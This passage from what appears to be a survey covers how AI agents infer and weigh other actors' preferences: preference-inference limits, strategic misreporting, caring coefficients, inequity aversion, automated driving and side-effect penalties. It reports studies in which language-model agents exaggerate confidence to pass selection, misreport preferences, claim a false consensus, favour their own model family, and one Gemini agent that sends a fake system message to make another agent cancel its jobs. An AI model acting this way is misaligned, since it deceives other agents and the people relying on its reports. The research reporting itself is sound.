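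This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. Another part doesn't need examples to support it. Suppose we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation of a person, and use a planner that minimises reward wherever the original maximises it. The new planner and rewards together predict the same behaviour and are almost exactly as simple as the originals, so simplicity alone cannot rule them out. Yet a system that acted on the reversed rewards would pursue everything the person wants to avoid.

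### Assumptions, other evidence and questions

People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake. Inference is therefore still possible, but a designer has to supply some assumptions that the data cannot. For example, assuming that people usually avoid pain is enough to reject the reversed reward function.

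Noisy rationality is itself such an assumption, and it works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A system that watches a smoker buy a packet every morning becomes steadily more certain that the smoker wants to smoke, because the formula allows for random slips but not for addiction. Designers can add particular biases to the planner, or start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to systematic errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors in the model of behaviour several common approaches can tolerate. It concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity and misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

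Another reply is to use more kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula can interpret many of them, once the system has worked out what the person was choosing between:

- Someone who switches a robot off has chosen "whatever the robot had done so far, followed by nothing" over what it was about to do.
- Someone who pushes a robot's arm has preferred the corrected movement to the movements that other pushes would have produced.
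- An instruction such as "Do not go over the water" favours the set of routes that fit it over the sets that fit other instructions.
- A row of neatly aligned shoes in a hallway is evidence that somebody made the effort to arrange them.

If the garden walker switches off a mower that is heading for the flowers while the owner is away, that is evidence that the walker values the garden. But every item on the list relies on people choosing approximately what is best for them, so a bias that affects all their choices will mislead the system each time.

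The system can also ask people what they want. An answer is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, and the system has to assume that people mostly know what they want and say so. For everyday questions, this is much safer than assuming a motive for a detour. Asking also settles the garden case quickly, since a walker who doesn't know about the path can say so. But *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) notes that people partly construct their preferences while being asked about them, and that language-model agents in long conversations tend to settle on an early guess. A system should therefore keep its estimate open to revision and avoid questions that push people towards one answer.

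### Imagining oneself in the other's place

A system can also use its own rewards to estimate what others want. If falling damages a robot, the robot might assume that falling is bad for others too. This approach, often called projection, rests on its own normative assumption, which is that others want what the system would want in their position. In Rother's version, a robot applies its own task models to its partner's situation to estimate how each of its actions would affect the partner's results. So far, this works only for tasks the robot has already trained on.

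Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built a simple learning agent of this kind. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Their agent trains this network on its own rewards as usual. After each step, it also constructs an imaginary state s* in which it and the other actor have swapped places, and uses its own network to estimate how good that state would be. A second network, which chooses the agent's actions, learns to predict the target

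w · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − w) · γ · max Q(s*, a′).

Here r is the agent's reward, s′ is the real next state, γ is the discount factor, and each maximum is over the next action a′. The selfishness weight w runs from 1, which gives ordinary Q-learning, to 0, where only the other actor's imagined prospects count.

In one grid world, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it kept operating, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. Harm to the robot ended the episode, and harm to the cat removed it from the room. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time during training. Their consideration put them at a disadvantage, because the cat was the only danger in the room and a selfish robot could get rid of it. The less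 selfish robots did eventually learn to survive without harming the cat.

In a second world, a robot and a person could collect nine batteries. An actor's first battery was worth 1 point, its second 0.9, its third 0.8, and so on. If the robot takes all nine, it gets 5.4 points and the person gets nothing. If it takes five and leaves four, it gets 4.0 and the person gets 3.4, which raises the total to 7.4. A selfish robot took many batteries, while a robot with w = 0.5 produced the most equal division. At w = 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the person.

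The agent never learned what the cat or the person wanted. Bussmann and colleagues gave the person the same diminishing returns as the robot and assumed that harm was as bad for the cat as for the robot, so the experiments could not show what happens when needs differ. In their example, a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat should not. An agent that assumes others share its needs could treat keeping the cat away from the socket as a harm. The experimenters also programmed the swap by hand, and the robot could imagine the cat's position even when it could not see the cat.

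Projection follows the golden rule of treating others as you would want them to treat you. For actors with different needs, Bussmann and colleagues suggest the "platinum rule" of treating them as they would want, which again requires inferring what they want. They propose using projection as a first guess about an unfamiliar actor, then correcting it with inverse reinforcement learning or with signals from the actor when something has gone badly wrong. That seems the right role for projection, since it can suggest that physical damage is bad for most embodied actors but is of little use for working out tastes or an organisation's aims.

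### Misreporting

Once the system acts on an actor's behaviour and answers, the actor has a reason to distort them, which the methods so far do not account for. Suppose an assistant orders one dish for Ana and Ben to share. It asks each to divide 1 point among the options according to how much they would enjoy them, then orders the dish with the highest total.

| | Sushi | Pizza | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
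| Ana's true payoffs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben's true payoffs | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If both are honest, they get pizza and 0.4 each. If Ana puts her whole point on sushi, the totals become 1, 0.4 and 0.6, so the assistant orders sushi. Ana now gets 0.6 and Ben gets nothing. If Ben exaggerates as well, sushi and curry tie at 1, and a coin toss gives each of them 0.3 on average. With Ana's payoff first, the possible results are:

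| | Ben is honest | Ben exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| Ana exaggerates | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

By trying to serve both people, the assistant has put them in another prisoner's dilemma, with exaggeration in the place of defection.

A different counting rule would not fully solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, and at least three outcomes can win, then either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes get a better outcome by ranking the options falsely. Gibbard extended the result to rules that use scores or chance, with slightly wider exceptions.

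The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences. If three housemates each have an ideal temperature and like other temperatures less the further they are from it, a thermostat can safely use the middle request. With ideals of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, it chooses 20, and the person who wants 22 gains nothing by asking for 30. If the thermostat used the average, the same lie would raise the temperature from 20 to 22.7.

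Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, apply the theorem to systems that learn from demonstrations. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's payoff without initially knowing what it is, so the person benefits from teaching it well. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot serves several people and typically maximises the sum of their payoffs, which gives each person a motive to teach it a distorted version of their preferences. In a small grid world, one person's best demonstration was honest when the other's interests overlapped with theirs, but dishonest when the other cared only about something the first did not value.

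The best way to distort a demonstration is also easy to calculate. Suppose a robot copies the average of two people's demonstrations, and one person wants it to water the roses 10 times a month. If the other waters them 4 times, the first can get this result by watering them 16 times. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, proved that a computer can quickly find the best demonstrations for a common family of learning methods. They compare this with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was making racist comments within a day because pranksters fed it extreme examples.

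One remedy for manipulation is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Someone who waters the roses 16 times to exaggerate a preference has to do the extra work and may drown the roses. If payoffs are whole numbers up to M, and people weight the direct results of their demonstrations more than M times as heavily as the robot's later behaviour, honest demonstration is best under every rule for combining preferences. Smaller weights also help. In a vote with three people and three options, weighting direct results and the robot's choice equally cut the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

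But an assistant can't always find the best compromise from people's favourites, even if they show them honestly. If Ana and Ben each cook their favourite dinner, the assistant sees sushi and curry and never learns that pizza would suit them best overall. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the assistant let each person have a given option only once, so that people move on to their next choices. With M options, the best possible total welfare can still exceed the expected result by a factor that grows roughly with √(M log M).

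The same problem affects the training of language models on human judgements. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) considered a setting in which k people compare a model's outputs and may misreport their judgements to steer it towards their own preferences. They proved that one strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad, for example by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. But any method that gives everyone the best outcome for answering honestly can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit.

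One method partly addresses the incentive to lie about preferences. It estimates each person's reward function separately, takes the median of each component across people, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. The gain from lying shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, and the result approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. The method assumes that the available policies can adjust each feature independently. This is a strong assumption, since making an answer shorter usually makes it less thorough.

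AI agents also misreport. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had language models state their confidence in a fixed answer under different payoff rules. When the system selected the most confident agents, average stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the eligible agents moved above the selection cutoff. The answers and evidence had not changed, so the increase was exaggeration. Adding a score that penalised inaccurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

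In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents ranked the partners they wanted under rules they could manipulate. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills first choices first, agents that misreported their preferences often got a partner they liked at least as much, sometimes at others' expense. Under a more complicated rule called EADA, misreporting often left them worse off. A system therefore cannot assume that another AI agent reports its preferences honestly, or even that the agent benefits from misreporting them.

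### Language models that serve several people

Language models can estimate people's preferences without a record of their behaviour. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) tested this on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. It gave models the categories of the proposed projects and background information about each voter, then compared their predictions with the voters' actual preferences. Llama-3.1-70B's predictions matched noticeably better than Qwen2.5-72B's. Both models are now old. The study also measured average overlap, so a model could score well by relying on what is typical of a group while misjudging the people who differ from it, who have the most to lose if predictions replace their votes.

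When people are available, the system can ask them what they want, but it has to notice whom it has not asked. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on scheduling a meeting for several simulated users, who did not always reveal all their constraints at once. A model failed if it found no time, chose one that broke a user's stated constraints, or assumed without evidence that someone was free. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 85.2% of cases when users disclosed everything at the start and 75.0% when they disclosed only part, or 80.1% overall. Llama-3-70B, a much weaker and older model, often settled on a time before asking for missing information, and in one case announced a consensus although a participant had said they had a conflict. The models did worse with larger groups.

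## Giving weight to other actors' interests

A system can know what another actor wants without acting on it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves this for a learner whose reward and inputs leave out what harms the other actor. If two worlds differ only in what counts as harm, the learner learns the same behaviour in both. In the paper's design, a separately learned measure of care rules out some actions, and the agent picks the remaining action that best serves its task. The more common approach is to add the other actor's payoff to the agent's objective.

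### Caring coefficients

The simplest objective of this kind is

U = own payoff + α · co-player's payoff.

The weight α is the caring coefficient. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 1 counts both payoffs equally, and one with a negative α gains from the co-player's losses. In the standard game, the agent's objective becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 + 2α | 3α |
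| Agent defects | 3 | 1 + α |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 2 + 2α > 3, and against a defector if 3α > 1 + α. Both conditions reduce to α > ½, because cooperating always lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the co-player's by 2. More generally, an agent with this objective helps whenever α is greater than its own loss divided by the other actor's gain.

Two agents with coefficients above one half both cooperate and earn 2 each. If one agent's co-player is selfish, the co-player defects while the caring agent still cooperates, so the co-player gets 3 and the caring agent gets 0. Cooperating is still the better choice under the caring agent's objective. At α = 1, for example, this outcome scores 3, compared with 2 for mutual defection, because the total payoff is higher. The caring agent's principal may nevertheless consider it a bad outcome.

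### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that some people care about differences between payoffs. If a player earns x and the other player earns y, the player's objective is

U = x − e · max(y − x, 0) − g · max(x − y, 0).

The weight e measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and g how much they dislike being ahead. Economists often call these envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that e is at least as large as g, and that g is at least 0 but less than 1. A player who is ahead and has g = 0.5 does not mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. At g = 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which seems implausible.

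In the standard game, this objective gives:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −3e |
| Agent defects | 3 − 3g | 1 |

The agent cooperates with a cooperator if its own guilt weight g is above ⅓, but it defects against a defector however large the weights are. If both players have guilt weights above ⅓, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium alongside mutual defection. If only one player has a guilt weight above ⅓, the other defects regardless, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

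When both equilibria exist, the players still have to trust each other enough to reach the better one. An agent that expects cooperation with probability p should cooperate if

p > (1 + 3e) / (3e + 3g).

With g = 0.6, it needs to be at least 76% sure if e = 0.5 and 94% sure if e = 4, because being exploited is much worse for a more envious player. Envy thus makes cooperation harder in a single round. Fehr and Schmidt show that envy can have the opposite effect when players can pay to punish each other, because envious players are willing to punish free-riders. In one experiment they discuss, roughly 80% of people contributed everything to a shared pool in the final round when punishment was possible, whereas most contributed little or nothing when it wasn't.

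*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of guilt and envy weights from 40 articles. The average envy weight was 0.467. The average guilt weight was 0.331 (95% interval 0.266 to 0.396), which by coincidence is almost exactly the threshold in the standard game. But people vary widely. In Fehr and Schmidt's original calibration, 40% of people had a guilt weight of 0.6 and everyone else was at 0.25 or below, so both members of a random pair would exceed the threshold only 16% of the time.

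*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested guilt (a dislike of earning more than others) and envy (a dislike of earning less) in groups of five learning agents. Each agent compared running totals of everyone's recent rewards, because agents rarely earn at the same moment. In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from the water supply, which earns nothing. Guilt helped in this game, but only if enough of the agents had it. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, and agents can fine each other. Envy worked better in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined those who took too much. Both feelings also gave the agents an early warning, since an agent that pulled ahead lost reward immediately, long before the apples ran out.

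Recent rewards can be a misleading measure of who is ahead. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that agents with strong guilt stopped eating apples in their version of Cleanup. An agent that had just eaten looked much better off than one that was cleaning, although apples would soon grow for the cleaner too. The problem went away when agents also used projection to estimate each other's future rewards. But when each agent could see only part of the map, the same estimates ruined cooperation by triggering guilt over gaps that did not exist.

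### Social value orientation in automated driving

Psychologists often express concern for others as an angle φ, called social value orientation:

U = cos φ · own payoff + sin φ · other's payoff.

For angles φ below 90°, dividing by cos φ gives a caring coefficient of tan φ. The threshold of one half in the standard game therefore corresponds to an angle of about 27°.

| Angle | Usual name | Caring coefficient | Choice in the standard game |
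|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | −1 | Defect |
| 0° | Individualistic | 0 | Defect |
| 45° | Prosocial | 1 | Cooperate |
| 90° | Altruistic | Own payoff has no weight | Cooperate |

*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites studies that find about half of people prosocial and 40% individualistic. The researchers represented how much weight a driver gives to others' interests relative to their own as an angle, and used it to help automated cars predict other drivers. Suppose a car needs to turn left across oncoming traffic. It calculates how an approaching driver would behave at each of several angles, compares these paths with the driver's actual path, and uses the angle that fits best. A prosocial driver will probably brake to let the car turn, while an egoistic one will not.

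On recorded motorway merges, estimating how much each driver cared about the others, and updating that estimate as they drove, reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 25% compared with predicting each car on its own. Treating drivers as selfish players in a game reduced the error by only 5%. Keeping the angle that represents drivers' concern for others fixed at its best value reduced it by 18%. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing drivers to care about each other, and updating the estimate improved the predictions further.

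Designers can choose how much weight an automated car gives to others' interests, but more weight is not always better. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared planners that minimised risk to the car (egoistic), to everyone else (altruistic), or to both. The egoistic and altruistic planners each put significantly more risk on the side they ignored. The planner that considered both sides kept each side's risk almost as low as the planner that considered only that side.

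Two considerate drivers can also get in each other's way. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in a game where one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle. Players earned a bonus for crossing first, lost points for changing speed, and lost far more for colliding. In the best encounters, the two players' angles quickly came to add up to about 90°, with one player claiming priority and the other yielding. Both players raced ahead when the sum was lower and held back when it was higher. Language models became safer but much too hesitant when told to put avoiding collisions above crossing first. They coordinated better with people when the prompt also described how people decide who goes first.

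*SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out that a single angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, from a selfish one, who cares a lot about their own. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) notes that some benefits, such as avoiding a collision, do not divide neatly into one's own and the other driver's because both drivers share them.

### Considerate agents in a shared workshop

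*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that can consider others without knowing who they are. In the basic setting, the agent completes its task and leaves before others use the same environment. The agent has a list of possible value functions. Each value function V gives the total future reward that someone could expect from a state, and P(V) is the probability that V is the relevant one. The list could describe several people, or several guesses about one person.

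While it works, the agent receives α₁ times its ordinary reward. When it finishes, leaving the environment in state s′, it also receives γ · α₂ · F(s′), where γ is the discount factor and α₂ is the caring coefficient for others. Alamdari and colleagues offer three versions of F:

- Expected: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average future return.
- Worst-case: F(s′) = min V(s′), the lowest return under any value function with a probability above zero.
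- No worse than before: F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the agent started.

The last version gives the agent no credit for improving on the starting state, so it discourages harm without encouraging help. This makes it similar to the side-effect penalties in the next section.

In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, and each loses a point for every step it takes. The acting agent chooses where to leave the doll. With the expected version, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it makes the longest walk any of them would need to take as short as possible. With the no-worse version, it puts the doll back where it found it, because leaving it anywhere else would make the walk longer for one of the others.

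Because the agent is judged only at the end, it might avoid a penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the agent loses points at every step, future rewards count in full and the agent can always reach an end. Under those conditions, an agent that never finished would lose infinitely many points.

Their main experiments use Craft World, a grid where agents collect wood and a hammer, then make a box in a factory. The factory has only one key, and an agent can leave with it. In one version, two agents work at the same time. The second follows a fixed routine, and the first learns with α₁ = 1 and different values of α₂:

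| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the caring agent does | Caring agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the same rule as in the standard game. When the caring agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second agent gains 90, so returning the key is worthwhile if α₂ > 1/90, or about 0.011. If the caring agent also lets the second agent go first, it loses another 8 points and the second agent gains 8, so this is worthwhile only if α₂ > 1. Letting the second agent go first has no overall benefit, because it only changes which agent has to wait.

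The lower threshold is so small partly because the experimenters chose a penalty of 100 points for an agent that cannot make its box. If the penalty were 20, returning the key would gain the second agent only 10 points, and the threshold would rise to 0.1.

When the agents worked one after the other, high coefficients were wasteful. The first agent carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent, which could have fetched them with the same effort or less. The total reward was highest at intermediate coefficients.

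The agent can also have a separate coefficient for each actor. In another example, three agents are walking to an exit, and one of them owns a garden on the shortest route. The owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the acting agent's coefficient for the owner is 0, it walks through the garden. If the coefficient is 1, it goes around. If the coefficient is 10, it also spends 50 points on a fence to keep the third agent out, which forces that agent to take the longer route. A high coefficient for one actor can therefore harm another.

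In a follow-up paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) apply these formulas to pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems fit the values of many different people. They propose that an agent should pursue its own goals in a way that contributes to the whole group's welfare and, where people's welfare depends on achieving their goals, leaves them able to do so. For example, a robot chef in a shared student kitchen should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other people's food. They also suggest that members of a group could vote on a shared value function. The paper contains no new experiments.

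Neither paper explains how an agent would obtain a realistic list of value functions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) has the agent estimate its effects on others by projecting from its own experience.

### Combining several actors' interests

When an agent's choice affects several actors, it needs a rule for combining their payoffs. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. Suppose a robot has borrowed a ladder that Ana and Ben share, and can leave it in one of four places. The table shows how useful each place would be to each of them.

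| Place | Ana | Ben | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's shed | 14 | 1 | **15** | 1 | 14 |
| Where the robot found it | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Slightly nearer to Ben | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | **21** |
| Halfway between them | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

Maximising the sum of their payoffs puts the ladder in Ana's shed, where Ben can hardly use it. Maximising the payoff of whoever is worst off puts it halfway. Compared with the place slightly nearer to Ben than the shed, Ana loses 3 points and Ben gains 1. Maximising the product, often called Nash welfare, is a compromise that accepts a change if one person's percentage gain outweighs the other's percentage loss. The no-worse rule leaves the ladder where it was, since every other place is worse for someone.

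A generalised Gini function, also suggested in the 2024 follow-up, gives more weight to those who are worse off. The robot still chooses Ana's shed if it counts the worse-off person's payoff twice, but it chooses the halfway point if it counts that payoff four times.

The differences between these rules also appear in learning agents. In the cleaning game, Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents to value the others' average reward. These agents produced 1,530 apples, the highest total of any method, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's future rewards produced about 12% fewer apples but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They scored 270 on a version of Nash welfare that uses an average instead of a raw product, compared with 70 for the more productive group. Ranking the groups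 only by total apples would put the less equal group first.

### Comparing payoffs and choosing weights

All of these methods compare one actor's payoffs with another's, but the payoffs have no common unit. As the previous section explained, an actor's behaviour does not reveal the scale of its payoffs. Suppose Ben's preferences stay the same but the robot records them on a scale ten times as large. The sum now favours the halfway point and the worst-off rule favours Ana's shed, the reverse of before. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that the caring coefficients could correct for different scales, but admit that the right values may be hard to find.

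The product avoids this difficulty, because multiplying all of Ben's payoffs by ten multiplies every product by ten. But it needs a meaningful zero point. If we add 10 to each of Ben's original payoffs, the product also favours Ana's shed. Mohamed and colleagues faced this problem in a game where some agents could end up with negative rewards, so they added 5 points to every agent's reward before calculating Nash welfare.

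Another reply is that many decisions do not need a precise comparison. In the simultaneous version of Craft World, an agent with a coefficient of 0.1 would still return the key if it underestimated the second agent's payoffs by a factor of eight, and would still not give up its turn if it overestimated them by the same factor. Precision matters more when the costs and benefits are similar. A system can also limit its concern to interests that are easier to compare. *SocialDriveGen* takes this approach, arguing that drivers can realistically consider each other's safety and comfort, but not goals they cannot see.

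Even with a common scale, someone has to decide how much each actor should count. Measuring how much people care about others cannot settle how much they should care. In deployed products, the choice also depends on who pays. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* suggests that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that protects their interests to one that always puts the common good first.

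Training can also lead a system to give other actors' interests a weight that nobody deliberately chose. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how five language models treated other AI agents in seven settings. In one, a model had filled a shared computing queue with jobs that would only just meet its deadline. Another agent then arrived and could not run anything unless the model gave up some of its places. Grok 4.3 gave up places most readily, although it almost never comforted a distressed agent in other settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most concern on average, but tended to offer comfort more than resources.

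Claude showed more concern when it had to give up less to help and when the other agent seemed more distressed, as we would expect from a model with a caring coefficient. But concern also depended on who the other agent was. Claude and Gemini treated members of their own model family better than others, while Grok treated its own family worse. Within a single setting, the rate at which one model showed concern differed by as much as 75 percentage points between recipients. Cassel and colleagues measured only behaviour, so a model may have shared its resources for some reason other than concern. Whatever the reason, a preference for its own family would still affect the other actors waiting for the same resources.

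### Taking advantage of a caring agent

An agent that cares unconditionally can be exploited, because it keeps cooperating with a co-player that always defects. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* reports a similar worry, that people may gradually learn to bully automated cars that always give way. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes pedestrians as stepping in front of such a car when they gain more than they lose by breaking a social rule.

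Language models already try something similar with each other. When a model in the queue experiment refused to give up its places, the other agent occasionally tried to deceive it. In one case, a Gemini agent used a fake system message to tell a Kimi agent that the simulation had ended and that it should run a command that would cancel its jobs. The models generally recognised such tricks.

Care can raise the total payoff even when the carer is exploited, as happens when a carer meets a defector in the standard game, and one might then consider the exploitation acceptable. But care can also lower the total by changing what others do. Suppose a person can rinse their dishes now and lose 1 point, or leave them and lose 2 points from living with the mess. A household robot could scrub the dishes later, losing 1.5 points. If the robot is selfish, the person rinses the dishes and the total loss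 is 1 point. If its caring coefficient is above 0.75, it will scrub any dishes left in the sink, so the person leaves them there and the total loss rises to 1.5 points.

Adding altruistic cars can also make traffic worse. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines roads shared by altruistic automated cars and self-interested human drivers. Adding the altruistic cars can reduce total delay, increase it or make no difference, depending on the road network and how delays grow with traffic.

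In the standard game, an agent with a fixed caring coefficient cannot cooperate with cooperators while defecting against defectors, because the threshold for cooperating is one half in both cases. Lowering the coefficient enough to stop it cooperating with defectors also stops it cooperating with cooperators. Inequity aversion lets an agent treat the two differently, but the agent still gets 0 in any round where it wrongly expects cooperation. Over repeated rounds, an agent can protect itself better by making its care depend on how the co-player has behaved.

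## Leaving other actors able to pursue their own aims

An agent that weighs other actors' payoffs must first estimate them, and it cannot determine what people want from their behaviour alone. It needs to know less if it instead tries to preserve what others are able to do. For example, a robot that keeps a corridor clear does not have to know whether the next person is heading for the kitchen or the fire exit.

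### Penalties for side effects

Researchers first developed this idea for agents with incomplete instructions. A designer who asks a robot to carry a box across a room may not think to mention the vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the agent's ordinary reward r:

r − β · d(s, s′).

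Here, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference between the two, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The simplest d asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But an agent that breaks eggs for an omelette can never get back, so it has nothing more to lose by setting fire to the kitchen. Relative reachability instead measures how much the agent has put out of reach:

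d = the average over all states x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It equals γᴺ if the trip takes N steps, where γ is a discount factor, and 0 if the trip is impossible. A room with two vases, each whole or broken, has four possible states. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75.

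Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use arbitrary goals in place of states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward it could earn under the i-th function after taking action a. Its reward for the action becomes

r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing).

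The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage actions such as disabling the off-switch, which leaves the agent better able to pursue almost any goal. The auxiliary functions can be random, and as few as five were enough in small grid worlds, apparently because actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason to care about side effects, which is that someone may want the agent to do something else later. When the agent finishes, it receives a bonus of

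β · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Vᵢ(s) is γᴺ if that task would take N steps from s. The agent also receives a small share of this bonus at each earlier step. In their experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

### Choosing the baseline

An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline may prevent changes that other actors want to make. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent that tries to keep its original options open takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

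Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. For the future-task bonus, this means replacing γᴺ with γ to the power of max(N, N′), where N′ is the number of steps the task would take from the baseline state. The agent then gains nothing by preserving tasks that would have become impossible if it had never acted. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

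| Agent's extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks a vase | Jams a box in a corner | Jams boxes in a two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated the bonus exactly, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. When a neural network approximated the bonus instead, the agent in the bottom row still jammed 0.53 boxes per episode in the puzzle.

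The inaction baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to remove the penalty. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The rescue is then penalised only once, and breaking the vase afterwards does not remove that penalty.

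But an agent sometimes should undo what it has done. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the moment-by-moment comparison, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing also leaves the vase broken, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted gives it a reason to close the door, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Telling these two actions apart requires knowing that people want the vase whole, and these methods try to avoid relying on that kind of knowledge.

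Doing nothing can also be a bad default. If a driver on a winding road would crash by doing nothing, spilling coffee over the seats looks harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

### Whose abilities the penalty measures

All three methods measure what the agent itself can still do. This is useful to a designer who wants to give the agent another task, but it can miss harm to everyone else. Alamdari and colleagues raised this objection and proposed counting others' expected rewards instead.

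A robot might borrow a hammer from a workbench and leave it on a shelf three metres up. The robot can still use the hammer or put it back on the bench, so it can still reach every state, and with γ = 1 its relative reachability penalty is zero. But a person who cannot reach the shelf can no longer do any task that needs a hammer.

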